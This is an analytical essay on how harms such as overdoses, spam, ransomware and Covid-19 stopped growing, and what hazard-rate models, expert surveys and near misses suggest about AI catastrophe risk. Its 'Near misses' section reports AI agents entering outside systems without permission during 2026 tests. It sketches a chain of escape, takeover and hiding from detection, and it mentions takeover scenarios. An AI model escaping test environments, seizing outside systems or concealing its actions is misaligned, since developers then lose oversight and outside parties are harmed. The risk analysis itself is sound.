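Researchers still disagree about why US drug overdoses declined. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, doubt that two prominent health policies explain much of it. Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in March 2023, but an early study found that only about 9 percent of pharmacies stocked it. Ambulance call-outs involving naloxone also fell by 25 to 30 percent, which suggests that people were having fewer overdoses, not just surviving more of them. A change in the law let more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, but the number of patients receiving it hardly changed.

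Changes in the drug supply are a more likely cause. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, doubling about every three years, before they began to fall in mid-2023. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) argues that fentanyl became scarcer. *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* (Singer, 2026) summarises that paper's evidence: fentanyl became less pure, police seized less of it, and drug users on Reddit reported shortages. Deaths also fell in Canada at about the same time, which an American policy could not easily explain.

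Deaths may also have leveled off because fentanyl had already killed so many of the people at risk, but Midgette and Reuter give reasons to doubt this. Fentanyl killed about 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023, while an official survey counted only 816,000 users in 2023. If the survey were right, deaths on that scale would soon have reduced the number of people at risk. Midgette and Reuter consider it a vast underestimate. They also note that overdose deaths in New York City doubled between 2019 and 2022, although fentanyl arrived there early and the effect should have appeared sooner.

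Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, two of the researchers behind the exponential curve, think growth may resume. According to Singer, they believe the pandemic temporarily pushed deaths above the trend and killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die in the following years. This could explain both a dip below the curve and a return to it. However, the gap has widened from 13 percent in 2024 to about 35 percent in the year to April 2026, which makes it harder to argue that the dip is temporary.

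### Road deaths

Road deaths in the United States rose from about 1,600 in 1910 to 12,000 in 1920 and 31,000 in 1930. They doubled every three to four years in the 1910s and every seven years in the 1920s. They then rose much more slowly and peaked in 1972.

| Year | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 billion | 24.1 | 13,300 |
| 1972 | 1.26 trillion | 4.3 | 54,600 |
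| 1992 | 2.25 trillion | 1.75 | 39,300 |
| 2023 | 3.25 trillion | 1.26 | 40,900 |

Driving was becoming safer long before deaths peaked. Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile fell by about 3 percent a year, but the distance driven grew by about 6 percent a year, so total deaths quadrupled. Over the next 20 years, deaths per mile fell by more than 4 percent a year and the distance driven grew by less than 3 percent a year, so total deaths fell.

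Both changes had several causes. Congress introduced federal safety standards for cars in 1966, and seat belts, better roads and action against drunk driving followed over the next decades. The 1973 oil crisis made fuel scarce and led to a national speed limit. Road deaths fell by about 16 percent in 1974.

Improvements can also stall. Since 1992, driving has grown by about 1 percent a year and deaths per mile have fallen at about the same rate, so the number of deaths each year has hardly changed.

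### Email spam

Spam grew from about 8 percent of email in 2001 to about half in 2003, and reached 80 to 90 percent by the end of the decade. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the ratio of spam to genuine messages is a better measure of the growth. That ratio rose from about 0.09 to 1 in the first two years or so, with a doubling time well under a year, and then to as much as 9. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky classed about 47 percent of email as spam, which puts the ratio back below 1.

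Action against spammers reduced spam suddenly but temporarily. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company whose servers controlled large networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, then recovered within months as spammers moved elsewhere.

Filters had a more lasting effect because they reduced both the harm to users and the income from each message sent. If a filter improves from blocking 99 percent of spam to 99.9 percent, spammers must send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of people. Google says Gmail now blocks more than 99.9 percent. Spam is still common in email traffic, but most users see little of it.

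### Ransomware payments

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or steal data, then demand money. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates the gangs' yearly income by tracing cryptocurrency payments. The later estimates, through 2023, come from CPO Magazine, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

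| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | $220 million |
| 2020 | | $905 million |
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | expected to reach $900 million |

Ransomware payments quadrupled in 2020, a doubling time of about six months. When they fell in 2022, Chainalysis wrote that "the trend is clear" (quoted in Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down*), but payments reached a record high in 2023.

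Chainalysis raises its estimates as it finds more of the gangs' accounts, so the latest year looks lower than it was, as it does in records of AI incidents. The first estimate for 2025 is 8 percent below the revised figure for 2024, but slightly above the first estimate for 2024. Payments have probably been flat over those two years, somewhat below the 2023 peak.

Police action helped end the growth in ransomware payments. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, covers payments that American financial institutions flagged. These rose by 77 percent to about $1.1 billion in 2023, then fell to $734 million in 2024, after police disrupted two of the largest gangs, ALPHV and LockBit. The number of incidents fell by only 2 percent, so the change was mainly in how much money the gangs collected.

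Victims have also become less willing to pay. The Record reports that 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share on record, as companies got better at recovering from attacks and learned that criminals often break promises to delete stolen data. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of incidents among the firm's clients ended without a payment in the third quarter of 2026.

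The attacks themselves have not levelled off. Gangs claimed 50 percent more of them in 2025, and *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claims in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Gangs mostly name victims who refuse to pay, so part of the rise may come from more victims refusing. But victims who refuse still suffer damage. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025. Payments are therefore a much better measure of the gangs' income than of total harm.

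### Carbon dioxide and Covid-19

Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has kept rising for much longer. Before industrialisation, air contained about 280 parts per million of it. The amount above that level was about 36 parts per million in 1959, 76 in 1992 and 145 in 2024, so it has doubled roughly every 32 years. The total concentration has grown by only about a third since 1959, and its growth looks much less exponential.

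Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown more slowly in the past decade than in the 2000s, but the gas accumulates, so its concentration would rise every year even if emissions stayed constant. People who burn fuel benefit at once, while the damage is spread across the world and over many decades. Unlike an email provider, which loses customers if it lets spam through, a power company often loses nothing by emitting carbon dioxide.

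Covid-19 shows how quickly growth can stop when people take drastic action. In March 2020, confirmed cases in many European countries were doubling about every three days. Governments closed schools and businesses, many people stayed at home even before they had to, and new infections fell within weeks.

Infections in the first wave of COVID-19 fell while many people could still catch the virus. A national survey found that only about 5 percent of people in Spain had antibodies after that wave, and further waves followed. Researchers still dispute how much of the fall in infections came from legal orders and how much from voluntary caution, but both were costly, and the world economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2020.

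Governments acted largely because forecasts showed hospitals filling up within weeks. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts can be right even if the harm never arrives, because people may act on it. Someone who later compared the forecasts with the actual number of deaths might overlook this and conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

### What ended the growth

| Harm | Doubling time in a fast phase | Growth before the peak | What slowed it |
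|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose deaths | 9 years | 29-fold, 1979 to 2022 | Disputed, probably changes in drug supply and use |
| Road deaths | 3 to 4 years | 34-fold, 1910 to 1972 | Safer driving and slower growth in distance driven |
| Spam per genuine email | Under a year | About 100-fold from 2001 | Filters, with temporary help from shutdowns |
| Ransomware payments | 6 months | 5-fold, 2019 to 2023 | Police action and refusal to pay |
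| Excess carbon dioxide | 32 years | 4-fold since 1959, with no peak yet | Nothing so far |
| Covid-19, first wave | 3 days | More than 1,000-fold within weeks | Lockdowns and voluntary caution |

The growth figures show that a harm can grow many times over before it levels off. They can't be used to predict how many doublings a new harm will go through, because they depend on where each record starts.

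A harm can stop growing because it runs out of victims, because potential victims protect themselves, or because governments intervene. Only the first happens automatically, and it is the worst of the three because most of the damage has already happened by then. Running out of victims may have contributed to the fall in overdose deaths, but it cannot explain the end of Spain's first Covid-19 wave. Growth in exposure can also slow partly on its own, as when most people who want a car already have one, but that slowdown alone would not have stopped American road deaths from rising.

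Defence and intervention depend on people who notice the harm and have a reason to act. A bank that must refund defrauded customers has a reason to act, but a website that profits from fake sexual images may not, so the harm could keep growing there until a government steps in. A forecast that AI harms will level off therefore has to identify who will stop the growth and how, rather than rely on the fact that many earlier harms levelled off.

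More than half a century passed between the early surge in American road deaths and the federal safety standards of 1966. If a harm doubled every year, a response that slow would come far too late. Governments can respond within weeks, as they did to Covid-19, but in that case the danger was obvious and they already knew that keeping people apart would slow the virus.

### Can these cases predict what AI harms will do?

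Six cases cannot show how often exponential growth lasts, because they are not a random sample. People remember harms that became large and forget those that doubled for a year or two and then disappeared, which makes fast growth look more persistent than it is. Asking why harms levelled off creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out those that haven't, such as carbon dioxide. The historical record also excludes any catastrophe that left nobody to record it.

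A fairer test would start with every harm that was doubling at some past date, such as 1990, and count how many were still doubling ten years later. We would still have to decide what counts as one harm. Cocaine deaths rose and fell while total overdose deaths grew exponentially, so the same epidemic could count as a harm that stopped growing or one that kept growing.

A more specific objection is that AI systems, unlike cars or fentanyl, can themselves adapt to defences. An AI agent can try another route when one is blocked, and if it discovers a weakness, it could share it with thousands of copies.

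But criminals change their tools and methods when the old ones stop working. Jalal and colleagues note that when the makers of the painkiller OxyContin reformulated it in 2010 and states tightened prescription rules, some users may have switched to heroin and fentanyl. Singer expects drug producers to respond to a fentanyl shortage with other synthetic opioids, some of which already appear in toxicology reports. Ransomware gangs increasingly steal data instead of locking files, because backups don't protect a company against a leak.

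Overdoses, spam and ransomware are better guides to deliberate misuse of AI than road deaths are, because in all three people found ways around at least some of the measures against them. Spam is the most encouraging, because filters also adapted and could learn from every new message. We can't tell from history whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, because in all of these cases humans had to work out the next move.

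## What can trends say about rare catastrophes?

Researchers can fit curves to data on fraud, overdoses and spam, even if the data are flawed. A permanent loss of human control over AI has never happened, so the count for every year is zero. Those zeros are consistent with a constant hazard rate, but also with one that doubles every year, if it started low enough. To judge how fast such a risk is growing, researchers have to reason from other disasters, economic models, expert forecasts and near misses.

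### From a hazard rate to a probability

The probability that a catastrophe has happened by year T depends on the total hazard up to then, which is the area under the curve of the hazard rate h(t):

P(T) = 1 − exp(−total hazard), where total hazard = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 percent a year. If it stays there, the total hazard after ten years is 0.01, and the probability is about 1 percent. If the rate rises continuously and doubles every year, the total hazard after T years is 0.001 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2, which reaches 1.48 after ten years. The table also shows a rate that rises linearly, by 0.1 percentage points a year.

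| Years | Constant rate | Linear rise | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 77% |

If the hazard doubles every year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe climbs from 10 percent to 90 percent in about four and a half years. If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year, the probability takes 105 years to reach 10 percent and 2,300 years to reach 90 percent. Someone who believes the hazard doubles annually and expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2040 should therefore expect a 90 percent chance by about 2044.

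Few people would be certain of the growth rate. Someone who gives the three columns equal weight gets a ten-year probability of 28 percent, more than nine tenths of which comes from the doubling case. So most of a person's estimate can come from the exponential case even if they think the risk probably isn't growing exponentially.

### What quiet years rule out

Suppose someone considers the constant rate and the doubling rate equally likely, and then five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 99.5 percent under the constant rate and 95.6 percent under the doubling rate, so their confidence in the constant rate should rise from 50 percent to only 51. After eight years without a catastrophe it should be 59 percent, and after ten, 81 percent. The evidence becomes strong only once a doubling hazard would probably have caused the catastrophe already.

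A common rule of thumb in statistics leads to the same conclusion. If a catastrophe has a constant yearly rate and hasn't happened in n years, we can exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/n. Five years without a catastrophe exclude only rates above 0.6 a year, which is equivalent to a 45 percent chance of at least one catastrophe each year. Excluding rates above 0.1 percent a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

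Large wars show how long a quiet spell can last by chance. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average gap between wars with more than 10 million casualties at 102 years. No war has passed that level since 1945. If such wars came at a constant rate, there would be a 45 percent chance of a gap of 81 years or longer, so the long peace among the great powers is weak evidence that the rate has fallen. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) studied 2,000 years of wars and concluded that the gaps between the largest ones do not support any particular trend. The record is too short to tell whether war has become rarer, and the record for advanced AI is far shorter.

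### When one event outweighs all the others

Trends can also mislead because disasters differ so much in size. A car crash cannot kill a million people, so a country's road deaths are similar from one year to the next, and a ten-year average predicts the eleventh year well. Statisticians call this kind of distribution thin-tailed. Deaths from wars and pandemics are heavy-tailed, meaning one event can kill more people than all the earlier ones combined. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which covers 2,500 years of pandemics, warns against comparing pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, because infections multiply.

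In a simple heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to x^(−a). The fit to war casualties in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* corresponds to an a of about 0.63 for the largest wars, so a war ten times as large is only about four times as rare. Since size rises faster than rarity, the biggest wars account for most of the expected deaths, although most generations never see one. Even after allowing for the upper limit set by world population, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a true average death toll considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars.

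The same reasoning changes how surprising a disaster should seem afterwards. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) finds that an attack on the scale of September 11 was not a statistical outlier, given the sizes of other attacks in the global record.

The trend in losses can therefore be flat even when the expected loss is large. Suppose that small AI accidents cost $1 billion every year, and that each year also has a 0.5 percent chance of an accident that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $6 billion a year, but there is a 95 percent chance that a ten-year record shows a flat $1 billion a year. If the hazard rate of the large accident instead doubles every year from that starting level, the expected loss rises to $81 billion a year after four years, and there is still a 90 percent chance that the record of those four years is flat.

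Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to estimate their tail, so we have to judge its shape by analogy. Harms that spread by copying themselves resemble epidemics and may be heavy-tailed. The NotPetya worm, for example, did far more damage than WannaCry, though both used the same leaked attack code. Separate accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, should be thin-tailed unless a faulty update reaches a whole fleet on the same day.

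### Catastrophes that build up

So far the catastrophe has been a single event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that it need not be. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers:

- In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event does the damage, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system.
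- In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust over time, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

Trends in everyday harms are little help in predicting a decisive catastrophe, which could arrive while fraud and accidents were falling. They matter for an accumulative catastrophe because everyday harms are part of its cause. The relevant measure there is the total damage society has not repaired, rather than the harm done each year. Like carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, unrepaired damage keeps building up even if the amount added each year is constant.

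A linear decline in society's resilience can make the risk of collapse grow exponentially. Suppose that society suffers one shock a year on average, that the sizes of shocks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that a shock causes collapse if it is larger than society's resilience, R. The hazard rate is then e^(−R) a year. At a resilience of 10, it is about 1 in 22,000. If resilience falls by 0.5 a year, the hazard rate doubles every 1.4 years and reaches about 1 in 150 after ten years.

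This result depends on the assumed distribution of shock sizes. If the chance that a shock exceeds R were proportional to 1/R, as it could be with heavy-tailed shocks, the same fall in resilience would only double the hazard, from a higher starting point. Societies also recover and learn from disruptions, so resilience may not fall at all. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds, and without them nobody can turn a trend in everyday harm into a date or a probability.

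### Models in which the danger passes

Economists have asked what hazard rate would result if people traded safety against wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start by observing that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. A hazard rate that stays above some fixed level, however low, makes catastrophe certain in the end.

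In their main model, technology A grows at a constant rate g, and a planner decides what fraction x of possible consumption to allow. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as risky products that people forgo. The hazard rate is:

h = k · A^α · x^β

Here k is a constant, α sets how dangerous new technology is, and β sets how well sacrifices reduce the danger. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rate grows exponentially, at a rate of α times g. Later, people are rich enough that extra consumption adds little to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner cuts x and the hazard rate falls. The paper calls this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

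Their simulation assumes a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent a year today from all technologies, not just AI. The rate grows by 2 percent a year until about the middle of this century, peaks at a little under 0.2 percent, then declines slowly. In this simulation, humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65 percent. The other 35 percent is the risk that builds up from small yearly hazards over the centuries they take to fade.

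Several changes to the assumptions would break this result:

- The value of extra consumption must decline quickly as people get richer. In the model, a parameter γ measures this, and survival is possible only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1 the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total is infinite.
- Sacrifices must be effective enough. If β is no larger than α, people can hold the danger down only by giving up consumption altogether.
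- Someone must be weighing costs and benefits for the whole world. A company in a race gains from being first and bears only a small part of the loss if things go wrong.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety does not respond to technology. Safety measures multiply the hazard rate by (1 + t)^(−2) on a fixed timetable, while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. The total hazard over all time is finite if k is 0.5 but infinite if k is 1.5, which makes catastrophe certain. The hazard rate falls every year in both cases, so even an observer who could measure it might not notice the difference for a long time.

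The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version claims to answer this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. It still assumes that the planner knows the hazard rate, but nobody knows that rate for AI.

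In this model, faster progress lowers total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A sudden ten-year leap forward would raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) maintain in a later version that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. But the conclusion can reverse if the danger comes from the act of developing technology and if many developments at once are riskier than the same ones in sequence. Many people fear this kind of danger from AI that accelerates its own research.

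The economist Charles Jones uses simpler hazard curves. In the main example of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a constant 1 percent yearly chance of extinction for as long as people run it. The hazard drops to zero when they stop. The best time to stop depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
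|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

If the yearly chance is 2 percent, people should not run the AI at all, whichever value of γ is used. Jones describes both hazard rates as "completely made up". In another version of the model, people face the whole risk at once when they switch the AI on. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for faster growth, or up to 29 percent if AI would also halve the ordinary death rate. The hazard does not grow exponentially in either version, and it falls only because people switch the AI off or the single dangerous moment has passed.

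Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens if nobody brings the hazard down. In one of their scenarios, AI has taken over the economy and keeps expanding it, with fixed goals that ignore the growing danger to humans. They compare three formulas for the hazard rate m as consumption C grows exponentially:

- m = k · C^ε, so the hazard also grows exponentially.
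- m = ε · log C, so the hazard rises by the same amount every year.
- m = M · (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1))), so the hazard levels off at a ceiling, M.

Extinction eventually becomes certain under all three shapes because the hazard never returns to zero, but the shape determines how long that takes. With a ceiling of 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. A hazard that levels off is therefore less reassuring for a catastrophe that can happen only once than it would be for fraud.

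Whether the hazard falls depends on how much people spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reasons from what people already pay to avoid danger. The typical American would be willing to pay about $100,000, more than a year's income per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, that willingness to pay justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income every year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. In the Kuznets model, the hazard falls only if governments and companies make sacrifices on roughly this scale.

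None of these models takes its hazard rate from data on AI, but they help show which assumptions a forecast depends on. Anyone who expects the danger to pass must believe that safety efforts will grow faster than it does. Expecting the danger to rise exponentially means believing that people will not or cannot react.

### What experts expect

Expert surveys at least put numbers on particular dangers. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 people with strong forecasting records, about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They asked how the answer would change if language models reached certain capabilities, and if companies and governments then took precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study,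 reports these median answers from the experts:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In these answers, the risk rises fivefold in a single step when AI acquires a skill, and precautions can reverse most of that increase. A series of such steps would approximate exponential growth if they came at regular intervals and each multiplied the risk, but the reported scenarios do not show whether a further capability would add to the risk or overlap with the last one.

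The experts anticipated that AI could match the virologists, but most thought it would not do so until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025.

A later survey suggests that the step was also smaller than the experts had said. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Although o3 had by then passed the virology test, their median estimate was again 0.3 percent, not 1.5 percent. The two surveys had somewhat different participants and definitions of the outbreak, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The estimates also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 percent to 1 percent.

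These forecasters then learned the results of an experiment in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use both AI and the internet, 5.2 percent finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent.

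Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would believe if a future trial went differently:

| Novices with AI who complete the tasks | Median chance of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The three points lie close to a straight line. Risk rises by a little over 0.2 percentage points for every 10 percentage points added to the novices' success rate, and the line ends at roughly 2.4 percent, when all of them succeed. The forecasters expected the success rate to rise only from 7 percent in 2026 to 11 percent in 2030, so their answers imply a slow, roughly linear rise in this risk. Those success rates could prove far too low, because the experiment tested models from mid-2025, much more capable ones have since replaced them, and forecasters have repeatedly been slow to anticipate what AI can do.

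The broadest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

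The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments add no new precautions. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12 percent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

These percentages are far higher than the biological forecasts, partly because the definition is looser. The financial threshold is low enough that ordinary crime might pass it. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative estimates, AI adds $50 billion to $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. They also caution that their own figures summarise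 beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The Delphi study's estimates don't show how risk changes over time, because they cover a single five-year window, and a constant hazard fits them as well as a doubling one. The gap between the estimates with and without precautions is more informative. The experts think practical precautions would almost halve the largest risks, so they do not believe that capability alone determines the danger.

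### Near misses

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute catalogued 19 unauthorised actions, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The known damage was minimal. Investigators of plane crashes and nuclear accidents have long studied such near misses because they are far more common than disasters. The link between the two is:

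hazard rate = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

People who see the 2026 cases as precursors argue that a catastrophe requires several barriers to fail, and that some of them have now failed. Suppose that an AI agent must escape its test environment, take over outside computers and avoid detection, and that developers had estimated the chance of each at 1 in 100. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is 1 in a million per attempt. If agents actually escape one time in ten, the combined chance rises to 1 in 100,000. It could be much higher if the barriers share a weakness, because a model skilled enough to break into a real system may also be better at hiding what it has done.

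The more reassuring interpretation is that testing exists to find faults before they cause harm. Developers who learn how a model escaped can close that route for every later test, so many disclosures in one year may make the next year safer. Some barriers also held, as when a maintainer of open-source software rejected an agent's malicious code. And near misses may be much more common in tests than in ordinary use, because tests often push models towards behaviour that developers want to discover.

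Nineteen cases without real-world harm provide only limited reassurance. Even if the cases were independent, with 95 percent confidence they would rule out only a chance of harm above about 15 percent per case. They were not independent, because one model was responsible for 17 of them. Repairs also provide limited protection, because closing one route does not stop a more capable model from finding another.

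Both readings can be right at once. If near misses doubled every year while repairs halved the chance of each one escalating every year, the hazard rate would stay constant. If repairs achieved nothing, it would double every year. Nobody has measured the chance of escalation, and disclosure dates mostly reflect when companies looked for incidents, so the 2026 cases cannot show how fast the hazard is growing. But they are strong evidence against any estimate that put the hazard near zero by assuming that AI models would stay inside their test environments.

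## What evidence would tell the trajectories apart, and how soon?

Trends in everyday harms are easier to test than trends in the risk of a catastrophe, because exponential, linear and bounded growth in everyday harms would produce different figures within a few years.

### What each curve predicts

In this table, every harm has 100 cases in the first year and 200 in the second. The bounded harm follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400.

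| What to measure | Exponential harm | Linear harm | Bounded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth factor | Stays at 2 | Falls slowly towards 1: 2, 1.5, 1.33 | Falls quickly towards 1: 2, 1.5, 1.2 |
| Harm per use, while use doubles every year | Stays the same | Falls to 50% of its starting level by year four | Falls to 45% of its starting level by year four |
| Harm per use, once use has levelled off | Doubles every year | Rises by the same amount every year | Levels off |
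| Earliest-affected groups | Grow as fast as later ones | Add similar numbers every year | Level off first |
| Harm after a new defence halves it | Regains its old level in one doubling time | Takes longer to recover the higher it had climbed | Never recovers if it was above half the ceiling |

Harm per use distinguishes exponential growth in harm from linear or bounded growth, but it barely distinguishes linear from bounded growth while use is still doubling. The result also depends on how use is counted. The number of people who use AI cannot exceed the world's population, so exponential harm would eventually require more harm per person, but the number of tasks given to AI agents has no such obvious limit.

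If voice-clone fraud began among English speakers and its harm were bounded, it would flatten in English-speaking countries while still rising elsewhere. But the total may keep rising even after harm to the first victims flattens. American cocaine deaths, for example, rose and fell while total overdose deaths kept growing exponentially.

A quicker test is to measure how fast harm recovers after a new defence is introduced. Suppose a filter permanently halves the damage from each scam. If total harm doubles every year, it returns to its old level in one year. If harm has instead grown by 100 a year to reach 400 in year four, the filter cuts the total to 200 and the yearly increase to 50, so recovery takes four years. A fast recovery could also mean that scammers have learned to evade the filter, so investigators would need to check whether it still works.

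### How long the test takes

The next table continues the same example with three possible ceilings.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Ceiling of 400 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 360 | 396 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 | 360 | 559 | 769 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,600 | 386 | 740 | 1,441 |
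| 6 | 600 | 3,200 | 395 | 865 | 2,538 |
| 7 | 700 | 6,400 | 398 | 935 | 4,073 |

In year three, exponential growth gives 100 more cases than linear growth. Random variation in the three yearly counts typically shifts this difference by about 35 cases, so the gap should be visible. With a tenth as many cases, the gap would be 10 and the random variation about 11, so the test would fail to distinguish exponential from linear growth.

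Changes in reporting are a bigger problem. If harm grows linearly but people become 30 percent more likely to report it in year three, the count that year is 390, too close to distinguish from the 400 expected if harm doubles every year. In year four, the same reporting rate gives 520, well short of the 800 expected from doubling. The test therefore takes four years of data, or two more years after the first doubling.

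Telling the trajectories apart takes longer if reporting keeps improving. Suppose that reporting rises by 30 percent every year and accounts for part of the first rise from 100 to 200. A linear harm would then produce counts of 100, 200, 351, 575 and 901. A count that doubles every year would be 39 percent higher in year four and 78 percent higher in year five.

A low ceiling makes it easier to rule out exponential growth. With a ceiling of 400, there are 360 cases in year four, compared with 800 under exponential growth. But the bounded and linear counts are identical in year three, and the linear count isn't 50 percent higher until year six. With a ceiling of 10,000, the exponential count isn't 50 percent higher than the bounded count until year seven, when yearly harm has already risen fortyfold. With a ceiling of 1,000, bounded growth is hard to tell from linear growth, because the bounded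 count is never more than 48 percent above the linear count in the first ten years and falls below it in year ten.

Slower growth also lengthens the wait:

| Growth between the first two years | Gap between exponential and linear in year three | First year in which exponential is at least 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 27% | 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 1% | 14 |

Monthly counts would not shorten these waits much, because the curves separate only as harm multiplies. They would still help analysts notice a sudden change in reporting, such as a jump in the month when a new complaints website opened.

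Reported losses from online fraud in the US grew by about 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, or by an average of $3.5 billion a year. If they keep growing by the same percentage, they will reach $33.7 billion in 2027 and $54.4 billion in 2029. If they keep growing by the same dollar amount, they will reach $27.9 billion and $34.9 billion in those years. The exponential forecast is higher than the linear one by 9 percent for 2026, 21 percent for 2027, 36 percent for 2028 and 56 percent for 2029.

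A 30 percent shift in reporting could hide that gap until the FBI publishes its 2028 figures, probably in 2029. Such a shift is plausible because so few fraud victims file complaints.

### Data that would shorten the wait

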